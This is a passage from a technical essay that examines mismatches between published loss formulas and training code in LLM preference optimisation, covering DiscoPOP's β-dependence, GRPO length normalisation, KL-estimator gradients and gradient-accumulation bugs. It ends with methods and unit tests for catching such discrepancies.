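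At β = 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, DiscoPOP achieved a higher reward than DPO with less divergence. At 0.5 and 1, both losses produced lower rewards and more divergence, though DiscoPOP's reward was still generally higher than DPO's. In a comparison that also included the hinge loss and two other discovered losses, DiscoPOP's reward was slightly higher than the others' at 0.05 and 0.1. The figures are averages over ten rounds of sampling from each trained model, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't account for variation between training runs. That variation might be larger than the small gaps between the losses.

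A larger β is supposed to hold the policy closer to the reference model but, puzzlingly, the models trained with larger β here ended up further away, under both DPO and DiscoPOP. Lu and colleagues had rewritten the loss so that β would regulate only this distance. The sweep is therefore a poor demonstration of what the rewriting was meant to achieve.

At β = 0.01, where training got stuck on negative reviews, the reward was only about 0.15. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model was caught in the dip, and the shape of the loss function supports this. At this β, the bottom of the dip is at a margin of −11.9, where the ratio of the negative review's probability to the positive one's is about 140,000 times as high under the policy as under the reference model. To escape, a pair's margin would have to rise by 19, to 7.2, even though the loss increases along the way. At β = 0.05, the margin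 would have to rise by only 3.8.

After the loss spiked at β = 2.5 and 5, the collapsed model produced only undefined values (NaN). Lu and colleagues think a large gradient in the non-convex part may be responsible, and gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, might help. Steepness alone does not distinguish DiscoPOP from DPO, however. DiscoPOP's formula is a hundred times as steep at β = 5 as at 0.05, and DPO's initial slope grows in the same proportion.

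Numerical overflow is another possible cause. In single-precision arithmetic, exp(−βρ) overflows to infinity once −βρ exceeds about 88.7, which happens at a margin of −17.7 when β = 5 and −35.5 when β = 2.5. At β = 1 the margin would have to fall to −88.7, which is much less likely. By the time the exponential overflows, the formula's gate has rounded to exactly zero, and zero times infinity is undefined. A spike in the loss means that some margins have become very negative, so overflow would fit the order of events. Clipping might prevent the spike, but it cannot repair a gradient that is already undefined. Standard DPO code avoids the problem by computing the logarithm of the sigmoid in a single step. A safer implementation would cap the exponent before applying the exponential function.

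Lu and colleagues' broader explanation, that the search used a single β, is incomplete. A search over several values would probably have exposed the failures, but this does not explain why training worked at 0.025 and at 1, which the search had not used either. The failures also occurred with the rewritten loss, and the discovered code might fail at other values. At β = 0.01, the discovered code's dip is much closer to the start, but its bump rises 0.11 above the starting loss, compared with 0.03 for the formula, so it is hard to predict whether training would escape more easily with the code or the formula. At 2.5 and above, the discovered code would probably do even worse than the formula.

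### Does the dip catch bad labels?

Lu and colleagues used the same film-review data to ask whether the dip is useful. They hypothesised that it catches pairs with noisy or wrong labels. A loss that kept such pairs near a margin of zero, instead of forcing the policy to fit them, could be more robust.

They found that 1.35% of the training pairs lay between the bottom of the dip and the top of the bump. The two reviews in those pairs differed by an average of 0.98 in sentiment score, compared with 3.86 over all pairs. These pairs were therefore much closer calls than usual, which they regard as support for the hypothesis.

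The rest of their data weakens this argument. They report an average difference of 4.09 for the 6.22% of pairs below the dip, and 1.14 for the 92.43% above the bump. These two averages must have been swapped, because as printed they imply an overall average of 1.32, while exchanging them gives the reported 3.86. After this correction, pairs below the dip differ by 1.14 on average, almost as little as the 0.98 for pairs between the two turning points.

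Close calls therefore tend to end up with low or negative margins, whether or not they sit in the dip. Any reasonable preference loss would probably produce this pattern, because pairs that barely differ are harder to learn. Crediting the dip would require evidence that DPO, trained on the same data, handles these pairs differently or learns more from wrong labels. The test also used correct labels from a dataset with a known score, so it is better evidence about close calls than about wrong labels.

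### Which experiments tested which loss

Because the versions agree at β = 0.05, whether their difference affects a result depends on the β used. Lu and colleagues report in a second appendix that they trained every model in the dialogue task at β = 0.05 and used the same hyperparameters for the summarisation task. Only the film-review experiment varied β, and it has a separate script in their public code.

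| Experiment | Model | β | Loss tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and MT-Bench | Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 0.05 | Searched loss |
| AlpacaEval | Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 0.05 | Searched loss |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 0.05 | Searched loss |
| Film reviews | GPT-2 | 0.05 | Searched loss, in rewritten form |
| Film reviews | GPT-2 | Eight other values | Rewritten loss only |

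The mismatch therefore affects the claim that DiscoPOP works well over a range of β, because only the rewritten loss supports that claim. The same goes for the other rewritten losses in the film-review experiment. The mismatch does not affect the results on dialogue or summaries, which a reader can reproduce with either version as long as β is 0.05, or the film-review result at that β, where DiscoPOP did better than DPO.

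Lu and colleagues disclose the change only in the appendix. The main text presents the formula as a mathematical description of DiscoPOP and refers readers to the appendix for the code. Readers will notice that the gates differ if they read both, but from the main text alone they would reasonably assume that GPT-4 had written the formula with τ in it.

Other descriptions of DiscoPOP instead leave out the formula's τ. Two of the researchers worked at Sakana AI, whose page for the trained model it released, *DiscoPOP-zephyr-7b-gemma*, defines DiscoPOP by GPT-4's code. The page lists the learning rate, batch size and other training settings, but not β. At β = 0.5, the function on that page has no dip and the paper's formula does, so two people could use different losses and both say in good faith that they had used DiscoPOP.

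Sakana AI's announcement also printed the code that GPT-4 had generated. It reported that DiscoPOP earned more reward than existing methods while deviating less from the base model, and referred to good properties across various hyperparameters. Those results came from the film-review sweep. Except at β = 0.05, Sakana AI therefore credited the printed code with results from a different loss, which is an objective mismatch in the sense defined earlier. This could have happened unintentionally, because the researchers used the same name for both versions.

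### DiscoPOP in training libraries

Most people who try DiscoPOP will probably use a library implementation rather than copy code from a paper. They can select it by name in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, with defaults of β = 0.1 and τ = 0.05. The discovered code has no τ, so this setting suggests that TRL uses the published formula. Swift, another training library, describes τ as scaling the log-ratio before the sigmoid, which also matches the formula if Swift multiplies the log-ratio by β first.

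A user can check which version a library computes by giving it a made-up pair with a margin of 1 at β = 0.1 and τ = 0.05. The published formula gives a loss of 0.874, and the discovered code gives 0.835. If the library divided the margin by τ without first multiplying it by β, the loss would be 0.905.

If TRL follows the formula, its defaults do not reproduce the searched loss. The formula depends only on βρ, so doubling β from 0.05 to 0.1 has the same effect as doubling every margin. This moves the dip from −2.4 to −1.2 and raises the slope at the start from 0.039 to 0.078. Some evidence supports the defaults, since β = 0.1 was among the better settings in the film-review sweep, but that evidence comes from GPT-2. Hugging Face's description of the loss also cites the AlpacaEval and Reddit summary results, which Lu and colleagues obtained at β = 0.05.

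Hugging Face describes τ = 0.05 as the paper's recommended value. That is generous, since Lu and colleagues chose it to match the β used in their search. A user who changes β has to decide whether to change τ too. Keeping τ at 0.05 gives the published formula, while setting it equal to β turns the gate back into σ(ρ) and gives the discovered code. With both at 0.1, for example, the loss is almost flat at the start of training, whereas TRL's defaults give it a clear upward slope.

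Hugging Face's *Paper Index* has a separate recipe for readers who want to repeat the original experiment. It sets both β and τ to 0.05, which restores the searched loss but not all of the original training settings. The recipe uses the library's defaults of three epochs and a linear learning-rate decline, whereas Lu and colleagues used two epochs and a cosine schedule. It also puts 64 pairs on each device, which would make a batch of 512 on eight GPUs, while the released model was trained with batches of 128. These differences could change the resulting model.

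## Other training code that departs from its stated objective

The gap between DiscoPOP's formula and its code began with a function that GPT-4 wrote. People make similar errors when they write both by hand, and a popular library can pass an error on to everyone who uses it. Three well-documented errors concern how code averages a loss over tokens, how it penalises drift from the reference model, and how it splits a large batch into pieces.

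### Dividing by the length of the answer

In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers, and training raises or lowers the probability of each answer's tokens in proportion to its advantage, A, which is the amount by which its reward exceeds a baseline. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write the PPO objective as a sum over tokens. If every token has the same advantage, and leaving aside PPO's cap on the size of each update, an answer o contributes

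A · Σ log π(token)

to the quantity that training increases. They then read the loss code of five open-source projects that implement PPO, including TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. All five divide the sum by the number of tokens in the answer, |o|:

(A / |o|) · Σ log π(token)

In *Lecture 4*, Lambert compares ways of averaging using two short answers, one with 5 tokens and the other with 10. In each answer, one token has a loss of 10 and the rest have a loss of 1. The weights in the table include the division by the number of answers.

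| Method | Batch loss | Weight of a token in the short answer | Weight of a token in the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each answer, then across answers | 2.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Average over all tokens in the batch | 2.20 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Divide each answer's sum by a constant (10), then average across answers | 1.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Averaging within each answer gives a token in a 5-token answer twice the weight of a token in a 10-token answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and the baseline is 0.5. After division by length, a right answer counts +0.10 if it has 5 tokens and +0.05 if it has 10, while a wrong answer counts −0.10 if it has 5 tokens and −0.05 if it has 10. With the baseline held fixed, the code therefore maximises the average advantage per token, which favours short right answers and long wrong ones.

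Whether the five projects depart from PPO's formula depends on which version of the formula is used. Lambert prints the PPO loss with a division by the number of tokens, so code that divides by length matches that version. Liu and colleagues have a stronger case when the standard is the average reward, whose gradient contains no division by length. GRPO's published formula does contain the division, so the GRPO code matches its formula, but the formula itself differs from the gradient of the average reward.

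GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question. If 8 of 16 answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles every advantage. If only one is right, it is 0.24 and the division multiplies them by about 4. Very hard and very easy questions therefore gain weight relative to those in between. The common practice of dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch leaves the balance between questions unchanged.

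Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". In the code, they replaced the answer's length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens a model may generate. They compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. They kept growing under GRPO after the improvement had slowed, but Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter. Accuracy was similar under both methods. Because the comparison removed both divisions at once, it cannot separate their effects. It also did not test what the length division does in the PPO projects.

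DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning, wrote longer answers as training went on, and many people took this as a sign of developing reasoning skills. Two of the five PPO projects were attempts to reproduce that model. Some of the growth in length they saw may have come from how their code averaged the loss rather than from better reasoning.

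Conclusions about accuracy seem less sensitive to this choice. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only good answers with training on only bad ones. It then repeated the experiment with the corrected version of GRPO and found the same trends in performance.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the division by token count came from pre-training code, where texts fill a context of fixed length. The token count is constant there, so dividing by it only rescales the loss. In reinforcement learning, answers vary in length, so the same division changes the objective. TRL now offers the original GRPO loss, the average over all tokens and Dr. GRPO as separate settings.

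### A KL penalty with no pull

The KL divergence in RLHF's penalty is infeasible to compute exactly for whole answers, so training code estimates it using answers sampled from the current policy. The simplest estimator is log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), whose average over the policy's answers is the KL divergence by definition. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that if the code adds this estimate to the loss and differentiates it, the resulting penalty has no effect on average.

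Take a prompt with two possible answers. The policy gives answer A a probability of p = 0.8 and B the remaining 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The estimator equals log(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 when the policy writes A and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.916 when it writes B. Its average is 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193, which is the correct divergence. But the derivative of the estimator with respect to p is 1/p = 1.25 for A and −1/(1 − p) = −5 for B, and

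0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5 = 0

The true derivative of the divergence is log(0.8/0.5) − log(0.2/0.5) = 1.386, so a working penalty would push p down towards 0.5. The zero does not depend on these numbers. The reference model's probability is a constant, so it disappears from the derivative and leaves only the average of ∇ log π(y). That average equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because the sum is always 1.

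Changing the policy affects the average through both the estimator's value for each answer and how often the policy writes that answer. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled answers as fixed, so it omits the change in frequency, which here accounts for the whole gradient.

Many projects use a less noisy estimator from a blog post by John Schulman, which adds π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 to the log-ratio. The added term averages zero, so the estimate is still correct on average. The same post also proposed half the square of the log-ratio, which is a slightly biased estimate of the divergence. The table gives the average value and derivative of each estimator in the two-answer example.

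| Estimator | Average value | Average derivative |
|---|---|---|
| log(π/π_ref) | 0.193 | 0 |
| log(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1 | 0.193 | 1.875 |
| ½ (log(π/π_ref))² | 0.172 | 1.386 |
| True KL divergence | 0.193 | 1.386 |

The only estimator with the correct derivative is the one whose value is wrong. Schulman's less noisy version gives the derivative of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref, π), which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's. All of the penalty's effect comes from the term added to reduce noise, so doubling that term would double the penalty's strength but leave the average estimate unchanged.

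Both divergences are smallest when the policy equals the reference model, but they lead to different policies once a reward is added. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.1. The best policy writes the worse answer about once in 22,000 attempts under the intended penalty and about once in 21 under the reverse penalty.

In a language model, each token changes which tokens are likely to follow. Code that penalises tokens one at a time usually ignores this, so it computes at best part of the gradient for the whole answer.

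How much these errors matter depends on how far the policy moves. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, the version with no pull towards the reference model drifted furthest from it for a given reward, whatever the value of β. The reverse penalty did about as well as the correct one. They think this was because the policy stayed close to the reference model, where the two divergences are nearly equal. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. The two models started far apart, and training with the reverse gradient made little progress, while the correct gradient reduced the divergence. Accounting for later tokens reduced it faster.

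Tang and Munos found the errors by deriving the gradients, and confirmed them on a toy problem with 100 possible answers, small enough to compute the exact gradient. They report that the problem may affect TRL and Open Instruct, another open training library, and that the pseudocode in the GRPO paper describes the same practice. One remedy is to freeze the log-ratio, multiply it by log π(y) and differentiate the product. PPO code often avoids the problem by subtracting the estimate from the reward as a plain number. With the simplest estimator, only a penalty in the reward, as in PPO, has any effect, although Lambert describes it and GRPO's penalty in the loss as serving the same goal.

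Zhang and colleagues noticed the reverse divergence at about the same time and treated it as one possible design, whereas Tang and Munos call it a bug. A paper that states the reverse penalty and uses it has no mismatch between formula and code. Even then, applying the penalty token by token does not give the gradient of the reverse divergence for whole answers, because the code samples answers from the policy rather than the reference model.

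DPO avoids this error because its preference pairs are fixed before training. The policy does not affect which answers appear in the average, so differentiating the loss on each pair gives the correct gradient. Comparing DPO with RLHF could still be unfair to RLHF if its penalty does not work as described.

### Splitting a batch into pieces

A large batch may not fit in a GPU's memory. Gradient accumulation splits it into mini-batches, adds up their gradients and updates the model once at the end. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch together. For text prediction, Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) gives the correct loss as

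(sum of the loss over all tokens in all mini-batches) / (number of those tokens)

where the count leaves out padding, the filler that makes texts equally long. The company's Transformers library instead averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged the averages.

Suppose one mini-batch has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct loss is (20 + 90)/100 = 1.10, but the library's method gives (2 + 1)/2 = 1.50. Each token in the small mini-batch gets nine times the weight of a token in the large one. When every mini-batch holds a single text, the method is equivalent to the per-answer averaging that Liu and colleagues criticised.

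According to *Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024), a researcher first noticed the problem in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024 after seeing a higher loss with gradient accumulation than without it. Rounding errors were one suspected cause, but more precise arithmetic had not removed the difference. Daniel and Michael, who develop the training library Unsloth, removed the division by the number of tokens. The loss curves then matched however the batch was split, which showed that the division caused the difference.

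To measure the effect on the model, they trained a small set of added weights on batches of 16 texts, splitting the batches in different ways. The distance between these weights and those from unsplit training grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of pieces increased. They attribute 0.0068 to rounding. They also say the fix cut the distance more than tenfold, which is hard to reconcile with the rounding figure, since 0.0286 is only about four times 0.0068. They did not test whether the faulty weights produced worse text.

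They also offer a proof that the faulty method always gives a higher loss. The proof assumes that each text has the same total loss, which makes the loss per token lower in longer texts. Without that assumption, the faulty method can give a loss that is too high or too low. If the 10 tokens in the example averaged 1 and the 90 tokens averaged 2, the correct loss would be 1.90 and the faulty method would still give 1.50. A developer who looked only for losses that were too high could miss the error.

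*PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024) describes the problem as affecting most training frameworks. Hugging Face announced a fix the day after Unsloth's report. The new code sums the token losses and divides once by the total count. The fix may itself have been faulty. In the forum thread *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of version 4.46.1 reported that the loss was again much larger with accumulation. The user traced this to a line that multiplied the loss by the number of mini-batches, and found that the development version no longer inflated the loss.

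### Were preference trainers affected?

Ordinary DPO training was probably unaffected by the accumulation error, because a DPO loss produces one number for each preference pair, however long the answers are. If four pairs have losses of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, two mini-batches of two pairs have averages of 0.55 and 0.75, which average to 0.65, the same as for all four pairs. The example custom preference loss in Hugging Face's *Training customization* does this, summing log-probabilities over each answer and then averaging over pairs. A small discrepancy could still arise when the last mini-batch has fewer pairs than the rest.

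A preference loss with an added imitation term is more exposed to the error, because code often averages that term over tokens. The error could also have affected DPO indirectly, through the supervised fine-tuning that produced the starting model. Two preference losses tested from the same starting model would at least both have had that disadvantage.

The fix for text prediction would introduce a new error if applied to DPO. According to Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, the Transformers library now divides the loss by the number of predicted tokens if the loss function accepts that count, and otherwise by the number of mini-batches. Dividing by mini-batches suits DPO. Fireworks AI, which offers model training, recommends dividing by tokens for supervised fine-tuning and GRPO but by sequences for DPO. Its default is to divide by tokens, which would give less weight to batches with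 long answers if used for DPO.

Preference trainers had a different error in the same period. Safety's *Trl*, which reproduces the library's release notes, lists a fix in version 0.12 for a coefficient that was always zero during DPO training. The coefficient multiplied an auxiliary loss used to spread work among the sub-networks in models made of many specialised sub-networks. Anyone who switched this loss on still trained without it. The release fixed the same error in four other preference trainers, including those for KTO and CPO.

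Part of the accumulation problem remains in reinforcement learning. Hugging Face notes that one GRPO setting averages the loss over the tokens in each batch, but not over the accumulated batch. A token's weight can therefore still depend on how a user divides the work to fit in memory.

### When a departure from the formula helps

The half-squared estimator is a harmless case because it gives the right gradient, even though it is biased. Replacing it with the simplest unbiased estimator to fix the bias would remove the KL penalty altogether.

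Removing the penalty might even improve a model when a program can check the answers. Liu and colleagues omit it for such tasks because there is no learned reward model whose errors the policy could exploit, and they cite earlier work suggesting that this can improve performance. If a team used the faulty estimator on such a task, its model might, apart from the effect of the added noise, outperform one trained with a working penalty. The team could then wrongly credit the penalty for the improvement.

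Changes to GRPO's averaging have also helped. According to Hugging Face's summary, the 2025 paper *Tricks or Traps?* averages the loss over all tokens and divides rewards by their standard deviation across the whole batch. The paper reports consistent improvements over GRPO. Liu and colleagues also improved on GRPO with their method, Dr. GRPO, but they removed the standard deviation entirely because, they argue, it does not appear in a derivation from the average reward. These results are compatible, because both methods dropped the per-answer average and the per-question standard deviation. But if a method that keeps a standard deviation also does well, Dr. GRPO's success is weak evidence for removing it entirely.

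A good score is evidence that the training code works, but it supports the theory behind the formula only if the code has the property the theory says matters and removing that property makes the result worse. Tang and Munos made this kind of comparison by training the 8-billion-parameter model with the correct KL gradient and with the reverse one. The two did about equally well, so success on that task gives no reason to prefer the divergence in the formula. The imitation experiment does give a reason, because whether the model made progress there depended on which gradient was used.

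## How mismatches are found in code and formulas

Rerunning code rarely reveals a mismatch between the code and its formula, because the results can still match the published numbers exactly. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited 96 research projects in which AI agents had produced both the code and the report. The code reproduced the reported results in 33 projects, but in eight of those 33 it still conflicted with the report. Similarly, repeating the DiscoPOP search at β = 0.05 could reproduce the scores without revealing that the code and the formula differ at every other β.

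Finding such mismatches takes careful reading and some arithmetic. The DiscoPOP paper is good for practice because Lu and colleagues print both the code and a formula for each loss in their catalogue, and several of the formulas contain errors. Most look like typos that never affected training, but they would mislead anyone who implemented a loss from its printed formula.

### Compare the equations with each other

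The first check, which requires only the paper, is whether its formulas agree with each other. DiscoPOP's loss is defined in two lines, Equations 4 and 5, joined by an equals sign. The weight on the logistic loss is σ(βρ/τ) − 1 in Equation 4 and 1 − σ(βρ/τ) in Equation 5. These weights have opposite signs, so the two lines cannot be equal. At a margin of zero, Equation 4 gives a loss of 0.153 and Equation 5 gives 0.847.

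A reader can decide which line is right by finding a third statement of the same thing. The paper's list of discovered losses and GPT-4's code both have 1 − σ. The paper also states that the two components have equal weight at the start of training, which is true of Equation 5 but not of Equation 4, where the weights are −0.5 and 0.5.

Training with the incorrect loss in Equation 4 would push the policy towards the rejected answers for as long as it ran, because the loss falls without limit as the margin falls. With β = 0.05, a margin of −20 gives a loss of −1.31 and a margin of −100 gives −5.01.

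The same comparison shows a less obvious error in the policy focused loss (PFL), the lowest-scoring of the seven discovered losses. PFL applies half the logistic loss to pairs that the policy ranks correctly and twice the hinge loss to the others. GPT-4's code uses the margin ρ without β. The formula in the appendix uses βρ/τ, which equals ρ at β = 0.05. The formula in the main list omits τ and uses βρ, so at β = 0.05 it shrinks every margin by a factor of 20. The policy ranks the sky question wrongly, with a margin of 3, so the hinge part applies. The code gives a loss of 2 · max(0, 1 − 3) = 0, and the pair has no further effect on training. The formula in the main list gives 2 · (1 − 0.15) = 1.70, and training keeps raising the margin. Unlike the mismatch in DiscoPOP's gate, this one exists even at the β used in the search.

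Symbols can also change meaning between equations. In the derivation of the loss that halves the weight of pairs with negative margins, two lines use τ for the penalty of 0.5, although τ is 0.05 everywhere else in the appendix. A reader who used 0.05 here would give those pairs a weight of 0.855 instead of 0.45. The next line of the derivation prints 0.5, which confirms the intended value.

A paper's prose is worth checking in the same way. The main text gives Reddit posts as the source of the 694 test items for the summarisation task, while an appendix gives the film-review data. Only the Reddit posts make sense for that task.

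This check fails if every statement repeats the same error, or if the paper states the formula only once.

### Expand every definition

Equation 27, in the appendix, restates DiscoPOP with σ(βρ/τ) · f_exp(−βρ) as its last term. The appendix has already defined f_exp(βρ) as exp(−βρ), so the equation applies the minus sign twice, and f_exp(−βρ) equals exp(+βρ). The code computes exp(−βρ).

With β = 0.05, Equation 27 as written gives the sky question a loss of 1.136 instead of 0.849. The loss grows exponentially at large positive margins and is lowest at a margin of about −2, so training would end with the model shifted slightly towards the rejected answer.

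At a margin of zero, both versions give 0.847, because exp(0) and exp(-0) are both 1. A programmer who tested only the loss at the start of training would miss the error.

Expanding definitions also reveals a mismatch in the IPO baseline. Lu and colleagues describe IPO as (βρ − 1)², but the IPO code in GPT-4's prompt computes (ρ − 1/(2β))². As compared earlier, these are different objectives at the same β. The IPO score that GPT-4 received is therefore for the version in the code, and the version in the text might have scored higher or lower.

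### Follow the order of operations

A formula can contain all the right operations in the wrong order. The adaptive quantile loss (AQL) blends the logistic and hinge losses using a weight that depends on a threshold. At β = 0.05, the two versions of the threshold are

- code: 0.5 + 0.01 · (σ(mean of the margins) − 0.5)
- formula: 0.5 + 0.01 · (mean of σ(margin) − 0.5)

Because the sigmoid is curved, averaging the margins before applying it can give a different result from averaging afterwards. In the search, each GPU processed two pairs at a time. Suppose their margins are 8 and −2. The mean margin is 3, and σ(3) is 0.953. Applying the sigmoid to each margin first gives 0.9997 and 0.119, with a mean of 0.559.

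The next step is to trace the difference to the loss. Here the factor of 0.01 reduces it from 0.393 to 0.004. The code then multiplies the threshold by β, which reduces the difference to 0.0002, so the blending weight changes by only about 0.00005. The formula is wrong, but the effect is too small for any experiment to detect at this β.

A related loss, the adaptive quantile feedback loss (AQFL), has a misplaced bracket. Write m for its threshold. The code moves m a twentieth of the way towards the sigmoid of the mean margin:

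m + 0.05 · (σ(mean) − m)

The formula closes the bracket later:

m + 0.05 · σ(mean − m)

A sigmoid is never negative, so the formula can only raise the threshold, while the code lowers it whenever it exceeds σ(mean). With margins of 8 and −2, the threshold m starts at 3.12. The code lowers it to 3.01 and the formula raises it to 3.14. For the pair with a margin of 8, the weight on the logistic loss is 0.622 in the code and 0.619 in the formula. This difference is also small, but it grows as the margins spread out.

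### Look for calculations that do nothing

The loss with the highest search score, 7.978, is called "dynamic blended adaptive quantile loss" (DBAQL). Its code computes a moving quantile but never uses it. The printed formula also omits the quantile, so it matches the code and only the name is misleading. Any linter, a program that scans code for common mistakes, can flag a variable that the code sets but never reads.

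The DBAQL loss mixes the logistic and exponential losses, and the weight on the logistic part is the sigmoid of the variance of the margins in the batch. In a batch of two pairs, the variance is half the squared difference between their margins, so a difference of 5 gives a variance of 12.5 and a weight of 0.999996. The logistic part divides βρ by 0.9, so at that difference DBAQL is practically DPO with β = 0.056 instead of 0.05. The exponential part matters only while the two margins are close, as they are at the start of training.

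A linter does not catch a variable that the code uses but that has no practical effect. For example, AQL's threshold is supposed to adapt, but its formula keeps it between 0.495 and 0.505 whatever the margins are, so replacing it with the constant 0.5 would hardly change the loss. The code also recomputes the threshold for each batch, so it cannot track anything over time. One way to find such variables is to change each one in turn and check whether the output changes.

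Some unused calculations indicate a serious error. Baumgärtner and Gurevych include a case in which a paper defines a model's confidence on a question as the average correctness of several sampled answers. The code calculated that average but passed the maximum to the next stage. If one of four sampled answers is right, the confidence should be 0.25 by the paper's definition, but the code uses 1.

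### Substitute the published numbers

Papers often report values that a reader can put back into the formula. Lu and colleagues give DiscoPOP's local minimum as 0.785929 at −2.3714, and they label the horizontal quantity βρ. Suppose first that −2.3714 is the margin ρ itself, with β = 0.05:

- βρ is −0.1186, and the gate is σ(−2.3714) = 0.0854.
- The logistic loss is 0.7542 and the exponential loss is 1.1259.
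- The mixture is 0.9146 · 0.7542 + 0.0854 · 1.1259 = 0.7859.

This matches the reported value. If −2.3714 were βρ, as labelled, the gate would be σ(−47.4), or practically zero, and the loss would be log(1 + exp(2.3714)) = 2.46. The reported local maximum, 0.87829 at 1.44012, also contradicts the label, since the loss there would be 0.24 if 1.44012 were βρ. The label is therefore wrong, and the numbers are margins at β = 0.05, or equivalently values of βρ/τ at any β.

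The match also shows that Equation 5 produced the numbers, since Equation 27 gives 0.766 at a margin of −2.3714 and Equation 4 has no local minimum. This is good evidence that the errors in the other two equations are only in the printed text. It was worth checking because Lu and colleagues based their code for the film-review experiment on the printed formulas.

The wrong label also casts doubt on Lu and colleagues' figure of 1.35% for the share of film-review training pairs between the minimum and the maximum. The figure is right if they sorted the pairs by margin at β = 0.05. If they instead calculated βρ for each pair, as the label implies, and then applied the limits of −2.3714 and 1.44012, their interval was 20 times too wide, running from a margin of −47 to 29 at β = 0.05. The true share would then be at most 1.35%, and about 0.07% if the margins were spread evenly across that interval.

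They also do not say which β they used to train the model for this analysis. At β = 0.1, the turning points are half as far from zero, so sorting by unscaled margin would again make the interval too wide. The list of margins would settle the question, but the reported shares cannot, because most pairs could plausibly have margins above 29 after three passes through the training data.

Substituting published values into the formula works only where a paper reports enough digits, and it tests the formula only at those values. It also works on averages, as with the two values in the same analysis that must have been swapped.

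### Tests that a search could run automatically

An automated search can apply similar checks to each candidate before training. Lu and colleagues give only one example of their unit tests, a check for valid output shapes. The pseudocode below adds four tests that would take seconds to run. loss(β, ρ) runs the candidate's code, and formula(β, ρ) evaluates the printed expression. The equals signs allow for rounding.

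```
for β in (0.01, 0.05, 0.5, 5):

    # 1. Only the product of β and ρ matters
    for p in 1,000 random numbers between −2 and 2:
        require loss(β, p/β) = loss(0.05, p/0.05)

    # 2. The first update raises the margin
    require slope of loss(β, ρ) at ρ = 0 to be negative

    # 3. Extreme margins give sensible losses
    require loss(β, −100) > loss(β, 0) > loss(β, 100)
    require all three to be finite

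    # 4. The code matches the formula
    for ρ in 1,000 random numbers between −10 and 10:
        require loss(β, ρ) = formula(β, ρ)
```

The real code takes four log-probabilities, not a margin, so the test can produce a given margin by drawing three at random and solving for the fourth. This matters for losses such as PFL, which also depend on which answer the policy ranks first.

The next table shows how DPO and four versions of DiscoPOP would perform in single-precision arithmetic. The results come from the printed expressions, not from running existing implementations.

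| Loss | 1. Only βρ matters | 2. Slope at zero | 3. Extremes | 4. Matches Equation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not applicable |
| DiscoPOP, discovered code | Fail | Fails at 0.01 and 0.05 | Fails at 5 | Passes only at 0.05 |
| DiscoPOP, Equation 5 | Pass | Fail | Fails at 5 | Pass |
| DiscoPOP, Equation 4 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| DiscoPOP, Equation 27 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

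The first test would have saved the most trouble. With βρ fixed at 0.2, the discovered code gives 0.815 at β = 0.05, 0.792 at β = 0.1 and 0.730 at β = 0.5, while Equation 5 gives 0.815 each time. Five of the seven discovered losses fail, the same five that Lu and colleagues later rewrote. The search could have returned an error message to GPT-4 and asked for a version with β in the right place. The IPO code also fails, but harmlessly, because it is a function of βρ multiplied by 1/β². Allowing a different constant factor at each β would fix this. The test misses any loss that has β in the right place but something else wrong, such as Equations 4 and 27.

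The second test would have flagged all three of the defective candidates described earlier, including the failed attempt at label smoothing, as long as the made-up pairs included some on which the reference model favours the chosen answer. It would also have flagged DiscoPOP, whose first step lowers the margin, so a flag should be a reason to look more closely at a loss, not to reject it. The test also misses everything that happens away from zero.

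The test's result also depends on how it measures the slope. The loss that halves the weight of pairs with negative margins jumps from 0.312 just below zero to 0.624 at zero. Comparing its values on either side of zero suggests a steep upward slope. Automatic differentiation, which training uses, does not account for the jump and gives a slope of −0.0225 at β = 0.05. Training therefore raises the margin past zero even though the loss doubles there. Measuring the slope both ways and comparing the results reveals such jumps.

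The third test catches Equation 4, where a very negative margin gives a negative loss, and Equation 27, where a large positive margin gives a huge loss. At β = 5 it also catches the overflow that may have caused the collapsed runs in the film-review experiment. It doesn't check the shape of the loss between the extremes, so it misses DiscoPOP's dip. It would also reject the squared loss, which is designed to rise again once the margin passes its target.

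The fourth test is the most direct, but it has to vary both β and ρ, because the discovered code and Equation 5 give the same result whenever β is 0.05 or the margin is zero. It also misses any error that the code and the formula share.

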